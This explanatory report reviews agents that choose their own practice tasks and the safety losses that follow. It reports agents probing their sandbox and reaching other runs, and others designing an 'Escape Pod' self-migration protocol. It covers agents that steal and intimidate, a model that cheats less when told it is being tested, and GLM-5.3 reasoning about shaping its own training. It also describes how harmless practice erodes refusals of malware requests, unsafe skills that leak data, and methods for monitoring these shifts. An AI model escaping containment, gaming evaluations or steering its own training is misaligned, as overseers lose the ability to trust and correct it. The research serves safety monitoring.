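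The agents also found a technique the designers didn't know existed. Agent 1 had found that a block thrown straight up from the ground reaches a height of 19.6. When it threw one while jumping, the block reached 32.2, about six units higher than it had predicted. It guessed that the block inherits some of the thrower's velocity. If so, a block thrown while falling should not go as high as one thrown while standing still, and when the agent tried this, the block reached only 16.3.

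The simulator's code confirms the guess. A thrown object's velocity is

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $s$ is the chosen speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ the chosen direction and $\hat y$ a unit vector pointing up. A block thrown straight up at full speed leaves a standing agent at 16 meters per second. It would leave at 19.5 if the agent were rising at 10 meters per second, and at 12.5 if it were falling that fast. GPT-5.5 had added the last term while writing the simulator's code, without being asked for it. Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect and tested it. When the researchers deleted agent 1's notes on throwing while jumping, its time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. It also got more objects onto the Spire in the other test, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

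The island's designers therefore knew only some of what agents could practice there. A list of hazardous skills written before training could miss some for the same reason.

### Other agents left alone

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents almost nothing to act on, unlike an island full of movable objects, where building and throwing are obvious things to do. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered. Szeider told each agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, and also that it was "designed for continuous exploration". He ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the runs into three types of behavior.

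| Model | Carrying out projects | Experimenting on itself | Philosophizing about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An o3 agent designed an ant-inspired search algorithm that uses a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid, then wrote code for it and looked for bugs. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted that its next action would be to message the operator. An Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, then applied it to itself.

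The prompt may have encouraged the interest in self-examination. It told agents that they "exist in cycles" and that their final response in each cycle was a private note to themselves. But all the models received the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain why GPT-5 always took up projects while Opus 4.1 always took up philosophy. Three runs per model suggest a strong tendency but are too few to estimate how often a model would depart from it.

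*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, that could read and write files and run code. The prompt, like Voyager's, asked the agent to propose tasks, so it wasn't free to do nothing. It chose standard programming exercises, such as writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a prime-number checker. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to how common such exercises are in training data. The agent explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. When it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it proposed the task again. User feedback did change its next choice of task, but the agent didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon wore off.

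Many agents do very little without a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, folders of public-service records such as budgets and hospital staffing plans. In 1,800 runs with prompts such as "Do what you want", agents read the records 97% of the time but produced a file or set themselves a task only 18.7% of the time. The share of runs with a file or task ranged from 0% for one model to 90% for another, whose files were mostly boilerplate. In about a third of runs, the agent remarked that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to request one. These results make the island agents look less typical. Those agents had a stronger model, lasting memory and a steady stream of messages telling them to continue.

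Agents in the AI Village, where several models have their own computers and internet access, had far more options. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that during a free week, one agent made animated art, another built a program to fetch NASA's daily astronomy picture, and a third archived AI research papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary, which limits how much one can infer from it. The organizers had also asked the agents to avoid documents, spreadsheets and bug reports, so their choices were not entirely free.

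### Agents that had to earn their keep

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents accounts, memory, payment tools and a budget, and ran them on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money would stop, which the researchers treated as death. A timer woke the agents at intervals even if nobody had written to them.

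Masumori and colleagues built OpenLife on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Its default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals", instructed it not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power-seeking, and encouraged it to stay silent unless addressed. About a month into the run, the researchers removed these instructions. They told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabeled the assistant and user in the agents' transcripts as "Self" and "Other".

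Before the prompt change, the agents mostly reacted to messages from people or from each other. Afterward, the messages they started themselves increased steeply and became the largest share. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a slow reply would also count. They made several other changes during the run and had no comparison group that kept the original prompt. They consider it plausible that the new wording drove much of the shift, but say they can't separate its effect from behavior that would have emerged anyway.

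The need to earn changed what the agents did. At first they posted a lot, got little response and had trouble with blocked payment channels and failed logins. As their budgets fell, they moved toward writing that only they could produce, platforms that suited them better and relationships with particular contacts. None earned enough to survive on its initial $600, so the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named sami, the first money any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task.

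Some of their other projects were more directly about survival. The agents designed a system in which established agents vouch for one another's continued identity by signing records of their memory. They also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which the group would have to agree that an agent's host computer had failed before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere. These would be power-relevant skills if the agents could carry them out. But this wasn't drift, because the designers had made survival the system's purpose. The designers also supplied the money and sometimes implemented changes the agents requested.

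Masumori and colleagues report no harmful escalation, resource capture or attempts to get around containment. They add that this doesn't guarantee safety, because people metered the agents' resources, monitored them and could stop any of them. The agents also struggled to earn $5, so the absence of harmful behavior was partly due to a lack of opportunity.

### Room for power on an island of blocks

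The island agents learned power-relevant skills. Almost all of them discovered how to make new cubes, which amounts to creating resources, and twelve of the thirteen recorded the combination of jumping and moving that lets them reach high ground. However, the island has few techniques, so an agent that tried a bit of everything would eventually find these. The memory template also prompted the agents to record techniques.

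How the agents used those skills is more informative. Agent 9 wrote in its notes that the rock gave it "unlimited blocks", but it spent the second half of its run making patterns from the original twelve cubes. An agent with a strong tendency to accumulate might have kept throwing the rock. The hourly reset weakens this evidence, though, because it would have erased any stockpile. Only knowledge was worth accumulating, and the agents did accumulate it, steadily adding to their memory files and rarely deleting anything.

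The agents had no way to pursue other forms of power on the island. Each agent was alone, so it had nobody to shut out, persuade or rob. It didn't need food, and if it fell into the sea it reappeared at the starting point. Height gave it no useful information, since it already received the position of every object. The results therefore can't show whether the same agents would compete for scarce resources, protect themselves from shutdown or seek influence over people.

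The agents came closest to seeking wider access in early trials, before the main runs, when their environment wasn't sealed. The researchers saw agents read the source code that defined the island. Some found other runs in progress and began interacting with them, and some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment. This could have been ordinary curiosity, and reading source code is normal for a programming assistant. The researchers don't say how many agents did this. They then sealed off each agent's files and network, which was sensible but removed the best opportunity to see whether agents left to themselves would look for a way out.

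Szeider reports that in 18 text-only runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. The agents could have asked by messaging the operator, so this is limited evidence against a strong urge to expand. In another text-only experiment, Kozachek and Srivastava classified only 0.7% of turns as probing the limits of the environment, and in most of those the agent was reasoning about software modules that the system had blocked. Under the open-ended prompts, agents probed 0.34 times per run when they had real records to read and 0.87 times in a nearly empty folder, possibly because they had little else to examine there.

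Agents have behaved worse in richer worlds. In Emergence World, a simulated town, ten agents had to earn energy to stay alive. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a government in which agents could vote to create or delete other agents, add tools and redistribute credits. The rules banned theft, violence and hoarding, but Euronews (2026) reports that some agents stole and intimidated others anyway. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that reporting a crime had no effect, and that outcomes differed greatly by model. All ten agents in the Grok town died within four days, while all ten in the Gemini town survived, with some conflict and destruction of property. The experiment shows that some language-model agents will take from others when a world, unlike the island, contains things worth taking and imposes no penalty, but not what they would have chosen freely, because they had assigned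 profiles and goals.

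## Safety losses after practice on harmless tasks

An agent can become less safe even when it practices only harmless exercises, because practice can weaken its habit of declining harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by giving agents harmful requests before and after the agents had improved themselves.

Three of the tested systems generated their own practice tasks. In Absolute Zero, a model writes and solves short programming problems. In AgentGen, a model invents environments and planning tasks for them. In SEAgent, a model learns to operate a computer using tasks that another model writes to suit the learner's current ability. The other experiments used practice tasks from existing benchmarks or from the researchers.

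### After training on self-made tasks

Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute Zero models with the models they were trained from. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judging model rated as safe, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of 160 requests for malicious software that each model refused. The last column covers only the two coding models.

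| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refused to write malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

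Every score fell. Scores on the first three tests fell by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points, and some of that could reflect greater ability. A useless answer to a harmful request isn't harmful, so a model that learns to give better answers can look less safe even if it refuses as often as before. The malware results are harder to explain this way, since the judge counted only clear refusals. The smaller coding model refused about 50 of the 160 requests before the practice and one afterward.

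SEAgent also became less safe after training. The share of 140 risky situations in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and on phishing websites it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. This may be partly because SEAgent had become much better at using a computer. Its success on ordinary word-processing tasks, for example, rose from 4.4% to 31.8%. Some evidence suggests that it also became less cautious. Before training, it refused to put a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers on social media, but after training it started the task. GPT-4o's ratings of whether the agent intended to act unsafely also worsened in most categories. AgentGen's model also scored lower on a safety test for agents.

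Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from an Absolute Zero run and found only ordinary coding tasks. They trained a fresh copy of the smaller coding model to imitate the correct solutions from that run, instead of having it propose and solve problems by trial and error. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than under self-play. The copy never chose a task, so the loss can occur without the model choosing tasks during training. The researchers suspect that the pressure to get better at tasks overwrites a shallow layer of safety training, as earlier research found with models trained on harmless data. A run of the same length on human-written coding problems would show whether self-made problems add to the loss.

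A short course of safety training afterward recovered part of the loss. For the smaller general model, it raised the HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

### When only the memory changes

An agent can become less safe even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent, work on 50 software problems it was given and save strategies from them. Before it saved any strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests for malware. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

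The prompt may account for some of this drop. The researchers added the memories along with an instruction to use them to "help you complete the current task". They didn't test that instruction with empty or irrelevant memories. Telling the agent instead to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9% without reducing its success on software problems.

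In another test with supplied tasks, a program searched for the best way to organize several calls to a language model. It settled on generating three solutions and picking one. The refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step sometimes picked a more detailed harmful answer over a less complete one.

### Learning to act

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why memories of harmless tasks have this effect. They are a different group from the creators of Absolute Zero. They gave harmless web and household tasks to agents running on seven language models, and the agents saved lessons from those tasks. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured how often the agents carried them out.

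When the agents collected all their lessons before testing, success on harmful tasks rose for every model on all three tests. It rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, 3 to 12 points on household tasks, and 2 to 7 points on a broader set of web tasks. When agents instead kept adding lessons as they worked, the success rate rose early and stayed high. In a run of more than 800 steps, it rose only from about 52% to 55% but did not fall back.

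Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to what the lessons teach. An agent that saves advice from harmless tasks learns how to get things done but has few chances to learn when to stop. One saved household lesson reads, "Focus on the main goal and avoid unnecessary distractions." This is good advice for a harmless task such as fetching a mug, but one test asked the agent to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, which could start a fire. The agent retrieved lessons about activating key components, locating objects and breaking a task into steps, and then planned exactly how to do it.

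To test this account, the researchers had three people label the main cause of each case in which adding lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on the browser tasks, they attributed 45% of cases to advice that is harmless in most settings but risky in some, 50% to generic steps for completing tasks, and 5% to lessons that only helped the agent format its answer. Formatting accounted for more cases in the household tests, from 18% to 39% depending on the model. In those cases, the agent may have looked safe earlier only because it couldn't write a usable plan. The labels are fairly weak evidence for the account, because the labelers had to pick one of these three causes and couldn't attribute a change to chance.

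A better test replaced the lessons with longer instructions that took up the same space in the prompt. These are the percentages of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
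| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

This is good evidence that the content of the lessons matters, not just the length of the prompt. Retrieving more lessons at once also made agents less safe. Neither result shows that encouragement to act is what makes the lessons harmful, but another experiment comes closer. The researchers added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled what the agents remembered about them. Agents that remembered carrying out these tasks became more likely to carry out other harmful tasks, while those that remembered refusing became less likely to do so but also completed fewer harmless tasks. Both effects are consistent with agents tending to imitate their memories.

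Self-selected curricula could make the imbalance worse. Selecting tasks by learning progress or by Absolute Zero's reward skips those the agent always fails, and a task it always declines would count as failed. The agent would therefore keep getting tasks it attempts, with no practice at declining. Nobody has yet measured how much this contributes to the safety loss.

### Writing, retrieving and following an unsafe skill

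*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a more direct way that past experience can lead to harm. If an agent completes an unsafe task and saves the procedure as a skill, it may later use that skill on a harmless task. For example, a saved skill for setting up a software project might also send private settings to an outside server, even when the user asks only for the setup.

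The harm carries over only if the agent writes an unsafe skill, retrieves it for a later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues recorded each step separately. They ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Blocks of unsafe tasks alternated with blocks of harmless ones, with nine tasks of each kind, and three more harmless tasks followed in a new session. The agent kept only its skill library from one task to the next. The experimenters supplied all the tasks, so the results don't show that an agent would choose unsafe practice for itself.

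The experiments covered 21 combinations of four agents and six methods of writing skills, all using the same language model. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. With the EvoSkill method, every agent caused harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks. The SkillOpt method wrote very broadly worded unsafe skills for the agent OpenClaw, but the agent never retrieved them and did no harm. Measuring only harm would miss these skills, which could still cause trouble if a later task led the agent to retrieve one.

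When *Practice Makes Unsafe* replaced the unsafe tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless practice weakens safety, because they gave their agents harmful requests, while the new session in *Practice Makes Unsafe* contained only harmless ones. An agent could become more willing to carry out harmful requests and still do no harm when given a harmless one.

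A few unsafe tasks are enough to increase harm. In a separate experiment with two of the combinations, the harm rate in the new session rose from 16.0% with no unsafe tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The exact rates are doubtful, though, because the 16.0% baseline is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where agents that saved no skills caused almost no harm. One of the two combinations, Claude Code with the AutoSkill method, also caused harm in 34.7% of tasks here but only 16.0% in the main experiment, after the same practice schedule.

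### Checking skills when they are saved and reused

Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, works alongside an existing method for generating skills. Whenever the method proposes a skill, a language model rates the skill's risk and marks any unsafe passages. Another step can delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too general, but can't add anything. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and gets a lower risk rating. Otherwise, the original goes into the library with its rating attached.

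SafeEvolve checks skills again when the agent looks for one to use, ranking them by usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, that counts against every skill the agent retrieved for it. SafeEvolve retires a skill after two such outcomes, or if its risk rating is too high.

The researchers tested this on OpenClaw with two skill-writing methods. The table gives averages for the new session, which had 150 tasks across the two methods.

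| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Managing skills by usefulness alone | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also lowered the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks by 12.7 percentage points. Some skills combine a useful routine with an unsafe step, and repairing them can remove something the routine needs. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks. It recovered most of the lost usefulness but was slightly less safe than SafeEvolve.

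SecureClaw, an existing security tool for OpenClaw, prevented harm in only one fewer task out of 150 than SafeEvolve and left the agent far more useful. SafeEvolve had a clearer advantage in reducing the retrieval of unsafe skills, which happened about a third as often and could matter more over a longer period of use.

SafeEvolve cleans up the skill library, which limits what carries over from unsafe tasks, but it did little to make the agent decline harmful requests. During the learning phase, the agent completed 66.0% of the unsafe tasks, compared with 70.4% without protection.

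### What a list of tasks leaves out

Someone who monitored only the list of tasks an agent chose could still prevent some of this harm. If they recognized and removed every unsafe task in the *Practice Makes Unsafe* experiment, the agents would be roughly like those that practiced only on harmless tasks, where harm was 1.5%. But they would have to act before the agent saved a skill. Once an unsafe skill is in the library, the agent can continue to do damage even if every task on the list is harmless.

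The list would have been much less useful for Absolute Zero, whose problems were ordinary programming exercises in fixed proportions. It would have shown no drift among them, and checks that reject hazardous proposals before practice would have rejected nothing. Yet the coding model went from refusing almost a third of malware requests to refusing almost none, which the researchers discovered only by asking it for malware.

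## Detecting a shift toward hazardous or power-relevant skills

The agent has no assigned goal to be checked against, so an overseer has to compare it with its earlier self or with a similar agent that chooses its tasks differently. The overseer can compare the mix of tasks the agent picks, the skills it stores, its scores on tests of hazardous abilities it never trains on, and how much control it has gained over its surroundings.

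### The mix of chosen tasks

Researchers already track the difficulty, length and topics of tasks that models write for themselves. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) took 800 problems from different stages of an Absolute Zero run, had models attempt each one eight times, and found that later problems were harder. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the generated tasks got longer and took more steps. *Search Self-play* (2025) comes closest to measuring how practice is divided among skills. It sorted a proposer's questions into topics by the words they contained and found that the topics stayed balanced throughout training.

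A stable mix of topics doesn't rule out a shift toward hazardous skills. If computing stayed at a tenth of the questions but those questions moved from fixing printers to cracking passwords, a chart of topics wouldn't change. Detecting that shift requires labeling tasks for hazard directly, which self-play systems often don't do. *SCOPE* (2026), which trains models on open-ended tasks they write, filters out badly formed tasks but doesn't screen for harmful content. It recommends that future systems add such screening and monitor for "harmful topic drift".

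Screening, however, can hide a shift toward hazardous skills. In *ALAS* (2025), a model writes its own curriculum, and a filter redacts or removes unsafe items before training. If the hazardous share of proposals rose from 1% to 10% and a filter like this caught everything, the tasks that reached training would look as harmless as before. The overseer therefore needs a record of proposals before filtering, or at least the rejection rate for toxic proposals, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists among the statistics that should accompany a self-generated curriculum.

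*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) logs its checks on the curriculum only for analysis, not for use as rewards or filters. This would be a good rule for a hazard classifier too, because a proposer that lost reward for every flagged task might learn to reword its tasks instead of changing them.

Even a perfect record of tasks would miss a safety loss like that of the Absolute Zero models, which practiced only ordinary programming.

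### How many tasks it takes to notice

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hazardous tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and an agent's practice goes from 1% hazardous to 3%. For every 10,000 tasks, the classifier would produce these flags:

| | 1% hazardous | 3% hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tasks flagged | 90 of 100 | 270 of 300 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 194 of 9,700 |
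| All flags | 288 (2.88%) | 464 (4.64%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 58% |

At first, more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, so when the hazardous share triples, the number of flags rises by only about 60%.

Let $f_1 = 0.0288$ and $f_2 = 0.0464$ be the shares of tasks flagged in the two periods. The number of tasks the overseer must check in each period is approximately

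$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\big[f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)\big]}{(f_2 - f_1)^2}.$$

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test for a rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a rise of this size. The numerator is $6.18 \times (0.0280 + 0.0442) = 0.446$ and the denominator is $0.0176^2 = 0.00031$, so the overseer needs roughly 1,400 tasks per period. With a perfect classifier, the overseer would need about 600.

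That calculation treats tasks as independent. If they came in families of five near-copies, and the classifier always gave all five the same label, the overseer would need about 7,200 tasks. An overseer who ran the test every week could also expect two or three false alarms a year.

The classifier's error rates can also change along with the curriculum, which is a more serious problem. If they stay fixed, the overseer can calculate the true hazardous share from the flag rate, as in $(0.0464 - 0.02)/0.88 = 0.03$. But if the agent moves on to network programming, which looks more like hacking, the false-flag rate might rise from 2% to nearly 3.8%. The classifier would then flag about 4.6% of tasks even though the hazardous share was still 1%. Classifying more tasks doesn't fix this. People have to label a fresh sample at each stage of training, including tasks that the classifier didn't flag,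 to find out how often it is wrong.

### The skills an agent stores

A skill library like Voyager's consists of text, so an auditor can read it. Mao and colleagues tracked unsafe skills from when they were written to when they were reused. They had a language model rate how unsafe each saved skill's content was on a scale from 1 to 5. For unsafe skills, the model also rated how far the unsafe step went beyond the skill's original task and how legitimate that step would look to a reviewer.

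The last rating is needed because an auditor can learn little from a skill's name. The skill that leaked private settings was called "config-sync", which sounds like routine housekeeping. In 8 of the 25 task sequences, the harmless and unsafe tasks called for the same kind of automation and differed only in which data it handled or what it had permission to do. A backup script, for example, becomes a means of theft if it copies everyone's files instead of only the user's own. In another nine sequences, the harm came from a chain of steps that collected, processed and sent data, while the harmless tasks needed only part of the chain, so an auditor who read skills one at a time could approve every step.

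Many agents don't store skills as text. In the Crafter experiments of Ji and colleagues, only a numerical code identified the skill that killed zombies. Someone has to run such a code from several starting points to find out what it does, because the same code can produce different behavior near a tree and near a zombie. If the codes are continuous, nobody can check them all.

Another option is to look inside the network. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts, as the model trains on school mathematics problems. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to split the change in a trait's average level into a selection term (outputs with the trait earn more reward) and a transmission term (the trait itself changes during training). A feature's initial correlation with correct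 answers was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, though the size of the change varied.

A method like this might reveal that a self-selected curriculum was strengthening a hazardous ability before the agent used it. But the features in the experiment are identified by numbers such as 30882, and an overseer would first have to discover which ones mattered. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help explain why a shift happened as well as detect it.

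### Tests the agent never trains on

A held-out test can detect a hazardous ability however the agent acquired it. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. According to TechNode (2026), it uses the same base model as its predecessor, and Z.ai credited its gains, including stronger results at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to later training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Their tests don't identify which exercises taught the model to do this, and the results would have been the same whether engineers had assigned the exercises or the model had picked them.

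Testing a model only before and after training can also miss a temporary rise in power-seeking behavior. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested saved copies of the language model OLMo-3 for behavior such as self-preservation, acquiring resources and resisting oversight. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% around step 200, and fell to 11.8% by the end. For a larger version of the model, the study gives only the first and last rates, 35.5% and 22.4%, so it could have had a similar peak in between. An agent that chooses its own tasks or saves skills as it goes could act on such a tendency while it lasted, and the skills it practiced or saved might remain after the tendency faded.

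A low score is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment measured cheating, not hazardous skill, but a model that behaves better under test conditions might also hold back an ability.

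### How much control the agent has gained

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, offer a way to measure control from transcripts of what an agent did. Their version, effective empowerment, counts the influence of the actions the agent actually takes, not of those it could take:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}\right].$$

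Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action, and $s_*$ is the situation a random number of steps later. If a click raises a web page's chance of coming up from one in eight to one in two, the click contributes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits for that page.

Counting how often each situation occurs doesn't work well for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different situations. The method, called EELMA, gets around this as follows:

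1. A language model converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
2. The system pairs each moment with a later observation from the same transcript, and mixes in observations from other transcripts.
3. It trains one scorer to pick out the real later observation given only the current observation, and another given the action as well.
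4. The estimate is the average amount by which knowing the action improves the score.

The estimator has no access to the agent's goals or rewards. In a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as the direct calculations (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). Asking a language model to rate empowerment from a written definition gave figures 10 to 25 times too high.

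On WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites, the four models with higher estimates generally did better at assigned tasks on three of the four sites. On the shopping site, estimates and performance were unrelated, possibly because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. In a customer-service benchmark, estimates rose with model size for airline tasks but fell with size for retail tasks, where all the models did badly. The smaller models had been inventing invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they received raised their estimates because it looked like control.

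In the experiment most relevant to power, the automatic login was removed from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) Most of the evidence comes from passwords, since the difference for usernames alone wasn't statistically significant.

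High estimates therefore marked moments when the agent gained access, although nobody had specified that logins matter. The result is less informative about agents seizing authority, because the tasks required the login and the prompt in the paper's appendix includes the address of the password page. Using the estimate as an alarm would also require knowing how often ordinary clicks score as high as a login.

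On tasks set in a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites in 43 of 106 attempts, mostly to the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. Song and colleagues treat the high estimate as artificial, which makes sense for measuring ability. But an overseer watching for new access would want to catch an agent leaving its test environment, even if the cause was confusion.

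A larger problem with the formula is that the signal from gaining access would fade as the agent became reliable at gaining it. Suppose the right password always opens the administration pages and a wrong one never does. If the agent gets it right half the time, typing the right password contributes $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit for any page behind the login. If it gets it right 99% of the time, the contribution is about 0.01 bits, because the agent was already almost certain to get in. The measure also ignores permissions an agent holds but doesn't use, and the researchers note that it doesn't capture influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. A list of the accounts, permissions and machines an agent has acquired would fill some of these gaps.

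### What the model says about its choices

A language model that picks a task can also write down its reason, and an overseer may learn more from the reason than from the task. For example, two models could both choose to practice resetting passwords, one because users often forget theirs and the other to gain access to more accounts.

An agent's actions can contradict its stated reasons. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent operating a computer reasoned that a command giving every user full access to a file was insecure. It recommended a stricter setting, then ran the insecure command anyway. An agent's reasoning can also become harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks new to a model moved its language further from the original than supervised training did. Copies trained from different random starting points also became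 less legible to one another. Self-selected curricula often favor tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, so its explanations might be least readable when it is learning something new.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning is readable but its meaning isn't clear. OpenAI reports that by the end of one training run, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an evaluation or training.

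*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a pattern noticed at Apollo Research, a safety lab, in transcripts of standard tests. The model occasionally reasoned that its current actions might become training data and shape later models, and it took this into account when deciding how to act. Nobody had prompted it to, and the test environments didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and seeking reward during reinforcement learning.

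In the examples in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. It wrote that "dishonest hacks could poison training data" and called resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change those goals.

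Neither post describes GLM-5.3 choosing its own practice. A model that reasoned this way and did choose could influence its training by selecting tasks as well as by answering them. It might skip exercises that reward cheating because it didn't want to become a cheat, or skip exercises in accepting correction because it wanted to stay as it was. A classifier that counts hazardous tasks would miss both, because it can't count tasks the model never chose. An overseer would have to compare the model's choices with those its selection signal should have produced. For example, if learning progress predicts that 5% of practice should go to accepting correction and the model gives it almost none, the overseer would need to find out why.

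The model's stated reasons for choosing a skill would help detect a shift, but a model that understood how those reasons affect its training might write them with that effect in mind. Reasons that suggest an unwelcome motive are therefore stronger evidence than reasons that suggest a good one.

### An experiment that would measure the shift

A limited literature search in December 2026 found no study that tracks how much of a self-selected curriculum is devoted to hazardous or power-relevant skills as training proceeds. Alparslan and colleagues come closest, but they measured OLMo-3's behavior rather than what it practiced, and the model didn't choose its own tasks.

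The experiment could use a language model that trains on a sealed network of practice computers. Its goal space would contain pairs of tasks matched for difficulty, such as recovering a deleted file and recovering another user's password. Separate groups of runs would use the same model, prompt and computers, but one group would choose tasks at random, one by learning progress, one by a reward for difficulty, and one by a language model's ranking. The researchers would log every proposed task before any filtering, along with the attempts and training updates that followed.

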